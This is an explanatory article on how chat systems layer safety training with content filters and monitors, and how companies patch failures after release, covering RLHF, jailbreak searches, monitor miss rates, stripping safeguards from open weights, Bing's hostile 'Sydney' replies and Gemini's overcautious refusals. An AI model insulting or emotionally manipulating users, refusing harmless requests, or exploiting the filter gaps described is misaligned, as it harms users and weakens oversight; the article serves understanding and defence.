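# Content filters on trained chat models and the correction of safety failures after release

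## How training and filters are combined in a chat system

A chat system is a product in which people exchange written messages with a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. Their makers try to keep them from doing harm in two ways. They use safety training to teach the model to decline some requests and handle others with care, and they add filters, which are separate programs that screen what goes into the model and what comes out.

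Since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, companies have repeatedly corrected failures in released systems by rewriting instructions, adding filters, limiting use, retraining models and occasionally withdrawing a system. These corrections may be ordinary software maintenance, or a sign that alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as its makers and users intend, was unfinished at release. Deciding which requires knowing what part of a system failed and what part the company changed.

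### The path of one message

When a user asks a harmless question, such as which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, the model never receives it alone. According to Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the product first assembles one long text from its own instructions, the conversation so far, any documents it has looked up and the new message. The instructions are called the system prompt, and the product's operator places them before anything the user writes. A system prompt can set a tone, rule out a topic or lay down a procedure. For example, OpenAI uses it to hold the rules on when a model operating a computer must ask the user for confirmation, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) from July 2026.

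An input classifier also scores the message. A classifier is a filter that is a trained model, usually much smaller than the chat model, and it rates text as allowed or not allowed. Responses to a bad score vary. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists warning the user, blocking the answer and preventing the conversation from being shared. Anthropic's account of its child-safety measures adds automatic changes to the request.

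If the question about cleaners passes, the chat model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its safety training affects whether it answers fully, answers with a warning, or refuses. An output classifier checks the text, sometimes while it is still appearing on the screen. If the classifier flags the answer, the system replaces it with a stock refusal or uses a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. OpenAI lets GPT-5.6 users retry a prompt on a weaker model, and Anthropic built a fallback into Claude Fable 5.

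The last layer acts on users rather than individual messages. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. The company can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or suspend or ban them. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, so that one abuser does not cause a whole application to lose access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also trained its September 2026 model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

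From outside, a refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look the same. Lin calls the boundary between them "empirically opaque" for any model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the company keeps private. Published safety scores do not always help, because they may cover either the model alone or the model with its filters. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks on the model without the production filters. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared its own model with rivals that it had to test with their filters on, and it counted every automatic block as a safe response.

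### What fine-tuning and RLHF do to a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a base model is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of calendar data, because web pages run on in this way. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, turns the base model into a system that answers the question and stops.

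Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of fine-tuning that made ChatGPT possible. The standard recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. GPT-3 was first trained to imitate such answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts.

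Ratings came next. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine competing answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this is a cheap way to collect judgements. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training pushes the numbers to fit a simple rule:

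probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. If A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%.

In the optimisation stage, the chat model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts without human involvement, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, this process produces answers that score well but read badly, because the reward model only approximates what people like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's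 book, describes this penalty as protection against a noisy or mistaken reward model and warns that its strength can materially change how the final model behaves.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but two tests of bias showed no significant improvement. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so their feedback was noisy. When helping the user conflicted with avoiding harm, Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They left the harder decision of how the model should handle such conflicts to later work.

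RLHF is now one stage of training among several, and Lambert describes alongside it a newer method that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved safety training from a yes-or-no judgement of the user's intent to what it calls safe completions, where training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. A model trained this way should answer the question about cleaners with a list of combinations to avoid, but no recipe. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on attacks written by other models. Half the test prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training.

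### Why the ability survives the training

The penalty has an exact consequence. If optimisation ran perfectly, the trained model would end up with these probabilities for each answer to a prompt:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would give a harmful answer 20% of the time and refuse the other 80%, and the reward model scores the refusal higher by six times β. The odds of a harmful answer against a refusal fall by a factor of about 400, from 1:4 to roughly 1:1,600, which still leaves about 620 harmful answers in a million such requests. A bigger gap in reward lowers that number further, but no finite gap brings it to zero. Real training only approximates the formula, and it does so on the prompts that appeared in training. Nobody has checked the odds for requests with unusual wording, and jailbreaks exploit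 this. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Theorists have since proved versions of this point.

Experiments in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) are consistent with the algebra. They compared models taught to recognise dangerous material with a special tag throughout pretraining with models taught the tag only during fine-tuning. Attacks on the models taught late succeeded about 30% of the time, almost four times the rate for the others. The researchers concluded that alignment after the fact does not "amount to unlearning". They were arguing for their own method, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution, but its direction matches other findings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the fact that people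 design how a model learns, but not what it learns.

Fine-tuning and RLHF make changes throughout the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate safety layer to remove. Lin therefore lists the idea that safety training is a thin mask over an untouched original as one of six misconceptions, and the base model was never neutral either, because it absorbed the slant of its data. Lambert argues that the idea that training after pretraining only draws out what is already there fits light fine-tuning well, but that companies now use so much computing power on reinforcement learning that models acquire new behaviour from it. Even so, a model that refuses a request has not necessarily lost the ability to comply, because the training changes what the model tends to do.

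### Kinds of filter

The oldest filter is a list of words. It takes almost no compute and anyone can read it, but it ignores context. A list that contains "toxic gas" will block a harmless question about cleaners that uses the phrase and miss a dangerous request that avoids it. Hash matching is the equivalent for images. Anthropic compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse material. A fingerprint exists only for an image that someone has already identified, so Anthropic also runs trained classifiers to look for new material.

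Moderation classifiers score a whole passage. OpenAI runs an internal version of its moderation tool over prompts, answers and uploaded files. A company can train such a classifier to detect one narrow danger, as Anthropic has done with its Constitutional Classifiers for weapons misuse.

A general language model can also judge conversations against rules that the operator writes into its prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek's app combines such a judge with a word list. The app checks each user message against a list of sensitive terms. If a message matches, the app sends it and the answer to the company's general model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt containing eleven safety standards. These cover topics from illegal activity and invented private data to compliance with "local policies". If the model finds a violation, the system retracts the exchange. This kind of judge is easy to revise,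 because the operator can add a rule by adding a paragraph to the prompt. It is slow and expensive to run on every message, so the app uses the word list to select which ones to send.

Probes read the chat model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI added them to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and calls them activation classifiers. When the activity suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Activity patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new probes for each one, whereas a text classifier can be reused.

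OpenAI's monitor for biology and chemistry combines several of these. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes an early version, a reasoning model that monitored the prompts sent to o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025. The GPT-5.6 version has two stages and also covers cybersecurity. First, a fast classifier checks whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. Most conversations need no further check. Anything on topic goes to a second model, trained to reason about safety, which places the answer in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high risk. The topic classifier might well flag the question about cleaners, but the reasoning model should then let it through.

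On a deliberately hard test set, the complete GPT-5.6 system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. These figures measure recall, the share of harmful cases caught. Recall does not count the harmless conversations a filter blocks, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

### GOV.UK Chat: when the prompt was not enough

Small teams face the same choices with less money. *Output guardrails* (July 2024) describes one made by the developers of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website. Their testers had red-teamed the system, which means deliberately trying to make it fail, and found problems that the developers did not believe they could fix by rewriting the prompt. The developers decided to check each answer after the model had written it.

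The team considered three designs. Separate checks for each kind of problem would be flexible and easy to understand, but each one would add delay and another call to a paid model. One combined check would be cheaper and faster, but its long, complicated prompt might fail. A fine-tuned model might be the most accurate, but it would need a large set of examples and new training whenever the rules changed. The team chose the combined check, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and one standard message for any answer that failed.

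The deadline for a live pilot strongly influenced the developers' decision to drop fine-tuning. They had tested the combined check and found its accuracy good, but they acknowledged that they would have no evidence-based comparison with fine-tuning. They worried most about false positives, harmless exchanges that the filter blocks, because these would make the service less useful. They accepted false negatives, harmful exchanges that the filter lets through, for the time being because the pilot was closed. This trade-off is reasonable for a few invited users but becomes harder to justify as the number of users grows.

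### What the numbers do at scale

Suppose a service handles one billion messages and one in a million is harmful, for a total of 1,000. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful messages stops 950 and lets 50 through. If the filter also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, it blocks about a million of them, so fewer than one in a thousand of the messages it blocks is harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
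|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | about 1,000,000 |
| Let through | 50 | about 999,000,000 |

Most of the filter's blocks are wrong because harmful messages are rare, not because the filter is bad. To make even half of its blocks correct at the same recall, an engineer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in a million. Adding a second stage helps. If a slower model reviews the million flagged messages and clears 99% of the harmless ones, only 10,000 harmless messages stay blocked. But if it also clears 5% of the harmful ones, the number of harmful messages that get through rises from 50 to about 98. Operators constantly adjust this trade-off between wrongful blocks and missed harm. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI chose cybersecurity filters that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, and acknowledged that they would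 affect harmless users.

DeepSeek's figures show the same trade-off on a real system. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of the R1 model on 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English, with and without the app's filter. The filter reduced unsafe answers by about two thirds, from 25.2% to 8.5%, but raised rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. The remaining answers, which were both safe and useful, fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. Because all the questions were sensitive, the results don't show how the filter affects ordinary traffic.

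The failure rates of a model and its filter cannot simply be multiplied to get the failure rate of the whole system, because the only harmful requests that reach the filter are those the model failed to refuse. These are the odd, disguised or ambiguous cases that are hard for any system trained on similar examples. For example, a model might refuse 95% of harmful requests, and the filter behind it might catch 95% of harmful answers. If the filter did equally well on the answers the model let through, only 0.25% of harmful requests (5% of 5%) would get through both. If it caught only half of those answers, 2.5% would get through, ten times as many.

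OpenAI publishes separate recall figures for its GPT-5.6 monitor on prompts and on answers. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7% of prompts and 89.7% of answers. If the two checks failed independently on the same conversations, together they would miss about 1.3%, but the overall miss rate was 5.2%. In cybersecurity, independent failures would give a miss rate of about 5%, but the overall rate was 19.4%, barely better than the check on answers alone. If "overall" counts a conversation as caught when either check catches it, the two checks mostly miss the same conversations. OpenAI doesn't spell out that definition, but it is the natural reading. Both checks belong to one monitor, so their failures probably overlap more than those of a model and an outside filter would. DeepSeek's filter, which caught two thirds of what R1 got wrong, falls between the two imagined cases.

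Attackers make the overlap worse by looking for it. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across most prohibited requests. With blocking switched off, the best one it found let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 83.0% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 83.6% for the model in normal use, so safety training offered almost no resistance to this attack. The filters cut its success to 10.0%, and further fixes cut it to zero. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and counter those too by launch, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

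### Ways to patch a released system

A patch is any change a company makes after release to correct a failure. The six main types differ in how quickly a company can apply them and how broad their effects are.

| Patch | What changes | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Very fast: an edit to a text | Every conversation that carries the prompt, so far as the model follows it |
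| Filter | Word list, threshold, judge's rules or classifier | Fast for a list or threshold, slower for a new classifier | All traffic through the service, on the topics the filter covers |
| Usage limit | Length of chats, number of requests, who may use a feature | Fast | Everyone under the limit, harmless users included |
| Retraining | The model's weights | Slow, with new testing afterwards | Every use of the new version, sometimes with side effects on unrelated behaviour |
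| Rollback | Which version of the model runs | Fast, if the old version is still available | The whole update, including its improvements |
| Withdrawal | Whether the product or feature is available | Fast | All use of it on the service |

A large part of the system prompt's appeal is that developers can change it quickly. OpenAI says one reason it keeps its confirmation rules there is that it can update a policy rapidly once a problem comes to light. However, models usually but don't always follow the system prompt, which was the problem at GOV.UK Chat.

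A company may also patch a failure quickly in one layer and later move the correction to another. Coding agents sometimes overwrite a user's files, and OpenAI at first reduced this with cautionary instructions in the prompt. For GPT-5.6, it trained the model to be cautious and removed those instructions. This worked about as well as the prompt had. On a test of avoiding overwrites, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, against 0.88 for its predecessor with the prompt, and both scored 0.44 when the test also required the agent to finish the task correctly. A single finding can also lead to changes in several layers at once. Anthropic says it updated its classifiers and usage policy and fine-tuned its models after the child-protection group Thorn explained the usual signals of grooming.

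### Filters stay behind when the weights leave

Word lists, classifiers and account reviews are outside the model and belong to the service. When a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the download includes the safety training, because it is part of the weights, but none of these other safeguards.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released both an app and the weights of R1, the model behind it. Users who asked the app about politically sensitive subjects could see a separate filter remove the model's answers. Fortune (2025) reported that a question about the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang produced paragraphs on human rights violations, which abruptly vanished, and a stock line proposing another topic replaced them. Fortune also found that smaller versions of R1 running on people's own computers censored far less consistently. The comparison is a little unfair, because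 those models were unfiltered but also different and less capable.

The filter did not account for all of the censorship. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the censorship that remains when R1 runs locally, assembled 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the same prompts. Some of the censorship is therefore in the published weights, and R1's weights hold much more of it than V3's. Lin describes independent groups who countered it by fine-tuning R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, or by editing the weights most closely tied to censorship. The resulting models answered the questions and kept most of their skill.

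Many of R1's users were glad to remove its political censorship, but the same method would also work on protections that most people want. In DeepSeek's own tests, about one in four answers from the bare model were unsafe, compared with one in twelve from the app. The company recommends in *DeepSeek-R1* that anyone who builds a service on the weights add a filter like the app's. It cannot make them do so, and it cannot patch, roll back or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

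## ChatGPT and Bing in their first months

OpenAI and Microsoft ran ChatGPT and the new Bing on their own servers, so they could correct a fault for every user at once. Both companies expected to make such corrections. They released the systems as previews and asked the public to help find faults.

### ChatGPT's first corrections

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The model came from the GPT-3.5 series, and its training used nearly the same RLHF method as InstructGPT's, differing mainly in the data. OpenAI (2022) had trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers also chatted with the model and ranked several possible replies to the same message.

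Alongside the model, OpenAI ran a moderation classifier that warned users or blocked text. According to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, it checked for sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. A polite request for help with a fraud fits none of these categories, so OpenAI had to rely mainly on the model's training to stop such requests. Two weeks after the launch, Albergotti (2022) reported in *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques* that people, some of them outside the company, also monitored content.

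OpenAI listed ChatGPT's known weaknesses on the day of its release. The model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and the content filter would produce false positives and false negatives "for now". Small changes of wording could change an answer. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Users could report bad answers and both kinds of filter error on the chat page, and OpenAI offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful feedback. It particularly wanted reports of harm that arose in ordinary use, without anyone trying to cause it.

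The largest correction of these first months was a new model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI had trained it using feedback from ChatGPT's users and advice from more than 50 experts. The company reported that in its internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from users' feedback. OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer, and ChatGPT had been public for little more than half of that time.

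Training reduced both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals in GPT-4. An early version outlined how to build a bomb but refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while the released version refused the first request and answered the second. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked on the released version. The correction did not reach everyone at first, because OpenAI initially offered GPT-4 only to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers.

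### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft followed in February 2023 with a new version of its search engine, Bing, which included a chatbot built on the still unreleased GPT-4. The company had reason to be careful, because in 2016 it had withdrawn Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, soon after launch for posting racist and sexist messages.

*The new Bing* (2023) describes Microsoft's precautions. Testers red-teamed the bare model from late summer 2022, and a separate team then tested the finished product over many rounds. Classifiers screened prompts and replies, a system prompt (which Microsoft called a metaprompt) set the tone, and a waiting list controlled who could join. By April, Microsoft was also simulating conversations. Its experts wrote templates for chats that might go wrong, a second chatbot acted them out with Bing, and GPT-4 graded the transcripts. This method can test many conversations,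 but only of the kinds the template writers have thought of.

Bing's chatbot began to fail within days of its launch. While Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, was testing it, it began to complain about press coverage of its mistakes. It then called him short, ugly and overweight and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to the NPR report *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (GBH, 2023). In a chat that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus.

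In a column that the NZ Herald reprinted, Kevin Roose of the New York Times described talking to Bing's chatbot for more than two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him that he did not love his wife. When Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then went back to saying it loved him.

Microsoft offered an explanation on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the preview's first week. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

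Both causes fit how these systems work. By the sixteenth question of a quarrel, the text that the product assembles for the model may contain fifteen angry exchanges, and the most probable continuation is more quarrelling. The way Microsoft assembled this text was also partly at fault. In March the company changed the tags in it, which helped the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own earlier replies, as gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* explained.

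### A cap on conversations

On 17 February, in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited each session to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After each session the user had to clear the conversation so that the model would not see it in the next one. According to Microsoft's data, the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

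Although only 1% of conversations were very long, that was still a large number. Bing had a million testers by the time Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the disturbing chats were "literally a handful." If each tester had held just one conversation, 10,000 would have been very long.

The chatbot also began to respond to questions about its feelings or the name Sydney with a stock reply that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Either a new instruction or a filter could have produced this.

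Microsoft could quickly limit the length of Bing's chats because the cap was only a number in the product's software, whereas retraining would have meant collecting long arguments between the chatbot and its users, having people rate replies to them, and testing the new model. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, conceded at the time that the cap was the quickest fix available but not the best.

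The cap on conversation length did not change the model. After the same two hours of conversation, the model would have produced the same kind of reply, but Microsoft no longer let conversations get that long. The cap applied to every conversation, so it cut off patient discussions of a user's research as well as quarrels. Users asked for longer chats almost immediately. Four days after introducing the cap, Microsoft announced the first increase in *The new Bing and Edge*, and more followed.

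| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 |

The steps to 100 and 120 turns a day are from Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, and the last row is from Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). By September a session could run to 30 turns. Parakhin then wrote in a post quoted by OnMSFT that nobody reached the limit, and that it served mostly to slow down bots and remind people to start afresh when they changed the subject. Microsoft could have detected a change of subject automatically, but this would have required an extra model call and slowed the replies.

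Microsoft would hardly have raised the turn limit sixfold if hostile replies had continued at the old rate, so something besides the limit was probably reducing them. Candidates include the new tags, a setting that let users choose between precise and creative answers, and changes to the model. Mehdi cited "steady progress" by the engineers when he announced the increase to ten turns, but he gave no rate of bad replies, so it is hard to credit any one change. In April, Microsoft was still looking for more ways to deal with what it called conversational drift. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could also weaken in long conversations.

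### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing systems in steps and learning from each one. It described ChatGPT as the latest step and said that lessons from earlier releases, GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI argues that this approach helps it find failures and gives society time to adapt.

In its post on Bing's opening week, Microsoft wrote that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that failures like the one Roose had encountered "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Fortune (2023) reported this remark alongside statements by Microsoft and OpenAI that they had released the technology partly to get such feedback. In May, when it announced more features for Bing, Microsoft (2023) still called real-world testing critical to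 the product's success.

Testing before release is likely to miss rare failures. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a team that runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, while a preview with a million conversations should produce about ten cases. Real users also do things that testers don't think of, such as holding a two-hour conversation with a search chatbot about its feelings.

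In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in the same month as the new Bing, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be better than a sudden one. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI said a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy, pass regulations and work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

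Bing is a weaker example of the first part than Scott suggested, because its failure was not rare in long, personal conversations. Several reporters produced it within days, and a tester told to keep arguing for an afternoon might well have done the same. Microsoft maintained on 21 February that long and intricate sessions were not something it would "typically find with internal testing". Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* called this disingenuous because Microsoft employees had raised concerns internally the previous November. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre replies.

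*'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a public complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, reported that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude and, when Gupta threatened to report it, had replied, "You are alone and powerless." Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Mollman could not authenticate the replies, and Sydney ran on earlier models, so the cause may have been different. But the replies closely resemble those that Roose and others received three months later.

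If Gupta's report was genuine, it is evidence that real use uncovers failures, but it weakens the claim that companies then learn from them. The Microsoft representative who answered on the forum did not seem to understand the complaint. Parakhin later wrote that Sydney had run in several countries for a year without any complaints of this type, so the post had apparently never reached the engineers. A preview with real users is useful only if someone reads their reports and has the authority to delay the launch.

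### Who bears the cost, and who sets the pace

Finding failures this way exposes users to them. O'Brien knew that the chatbot could not think or feel but was still "deeply unsettled", and Roose lost a night's sleep. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that Microsoft had not released Bing responsibly, given the number of people it would interact with. Microsoft could answer that it had limited that number with the waiting list, required people to log in and made changes daily. Those are real precautions, but a preview with a million testers across 169 countries is still a large experiment.

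Bing's insults did little lasting damage, so the case for learning by release looks stronger than it would after a worse failure. A company can patch a model to prevent further insults, but it cannot recall instructions for a weapon once somebody has them, and a correction comes too late for a person who has already acted on dangerous advice. OpenAI accepts a version of this objection in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), its fullest statement of the policy. The company acknowledged that the risks of some future model might become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, in which case it might keep the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself.

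Competition is harder to answer, because it affects the judgement of when a system is ready. "Companies ultimately have to make some sort of tradeoff," Narayanan said. A company that tries to anticipate every interaction may take so long that a rival releases its system first. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that learning from released systems also fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. OpenAI earns money from releasing its models, so it has a motive to find the argument convincing, though that does not make the argument wrong.

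In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if another laboratory released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed disagreement over whether deployment helps safety to different forecasts of AI progress. If AI improves continuously, each system resembles the one before it, lessons carry over, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress comes in a jump, experience with weak systems may be of little use with a much stronger one, and the first serious failure may be impossible to correct. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test because people who expected continuous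 progress saw an opportunity to learn, while those who expected a jump saw a setback for safety. The company favored the continuous view but described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive".

OpenAI's statement also drew criticism for presenting GPT-2, a language model the company held back in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of an older and more cautious approach. Ijaz reported in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative* that Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. In his view, OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned, which was already iterative deployment. An earlier version of the statement, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, described the old level of caution as "disproportionate" to the apparent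 power of the systems. OpenAI's page now uses "outsized", presents such caution as a source of safety lessons and adds that the company "initially" did not release GPT-2.

By November 2025 OpenAI had also qualified the claim about adaptation. Its *AI progress and recommendations* considered a future in which superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, develops and spreads at a speed humanity has not seen before. Society might then be unable to adapt in the "normal way", and ordinary regulation could not be expected to do much. Gradual releases help society adjust only if the systems themselves improve gradually.

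OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restated the policy in July, after the company had paused access to a model that misbehaved in ways its tests had missed. The model's first users were inside OpenAI. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", OpenAI wrote, which is close to what Microsoft had argued about Bing. But the recommended practice had become stricter. A company should begin with limited, monitored use, keep the ability to pause or roll back, turn each failure into a new test, and only then widen access.

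Mowshowitz praised the pause and OpenAI's candour about it but did not accept that the problem was solved. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, published as thezvi, he argued that iteration works when a company uses a failure to find the underlying problem, but that a company that continues to "patch the marginal issue over and over" is sitting on a time bomb. He thought OpenAI had mostly improved at catching the model's misbehaviour and had done less to reduce its tendency to misbehave. OpenAI had also worked on that tendency by training the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, but Mowshowitz doubted that forgetfulness was the real problem. By his standard, Bing's turn limit was a marginal patch, and the new tags came closer to addressing a cause.

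Delaying release does not remove the danger either. OpenAI acknowledged later in 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that developing and testing models internally also becomes riskier as they become more capable. A company that delays alone may also lose ground to one that doesn't. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone, and called for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. Such rules would ease the pressure that Narayanan described in 2023, at least among companies in the same country.

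## Google's Gemini and the problem of wrongful refusals

A correction can cause new failures. At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini. It had tuned the feature to avoid the known faults of earlier image generators. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks, people were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that it would not draw white people. The pictures went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* dates the pause to 22 February.

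The next day Google published an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw its search and advertising businesses. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which suits requests for football players or a person walking a dog, but had made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those naming an ethnicity or a historical setting. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

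Both faults came from Google's attempts to avoid other problems, namely pictures of only one type of person and the violent images, sexual images and depictions of real people that earlier generators had produced. Raghavan blamed the model and its tuning, not a separate filter. He did not say whether "tuning" meant retraining the weights or adding instructions to users' requests before they reached Imagen 2, the underlying image model. He also did not say whether "over time" meant during development or after launch. If the caution grew after launch, a patch may have caused it.

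Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming. That was sensible, because this failure is weak evidence that only public release reveals such problems. A tester could find it in seconds by asking for a picture of a Viking, whereas Bing's hostility took a long conversation to bring out.

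### How images of people came back

The pause lasted about six months for paying users. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3. Subscribers to Gemini Advanced and users of the business versions got early access, starting in English. Google said it had improved the product, its evaluation sets and its red-teaming. Under Google's limits, which 9to5Google quoted in full, Gemini would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or "excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes".

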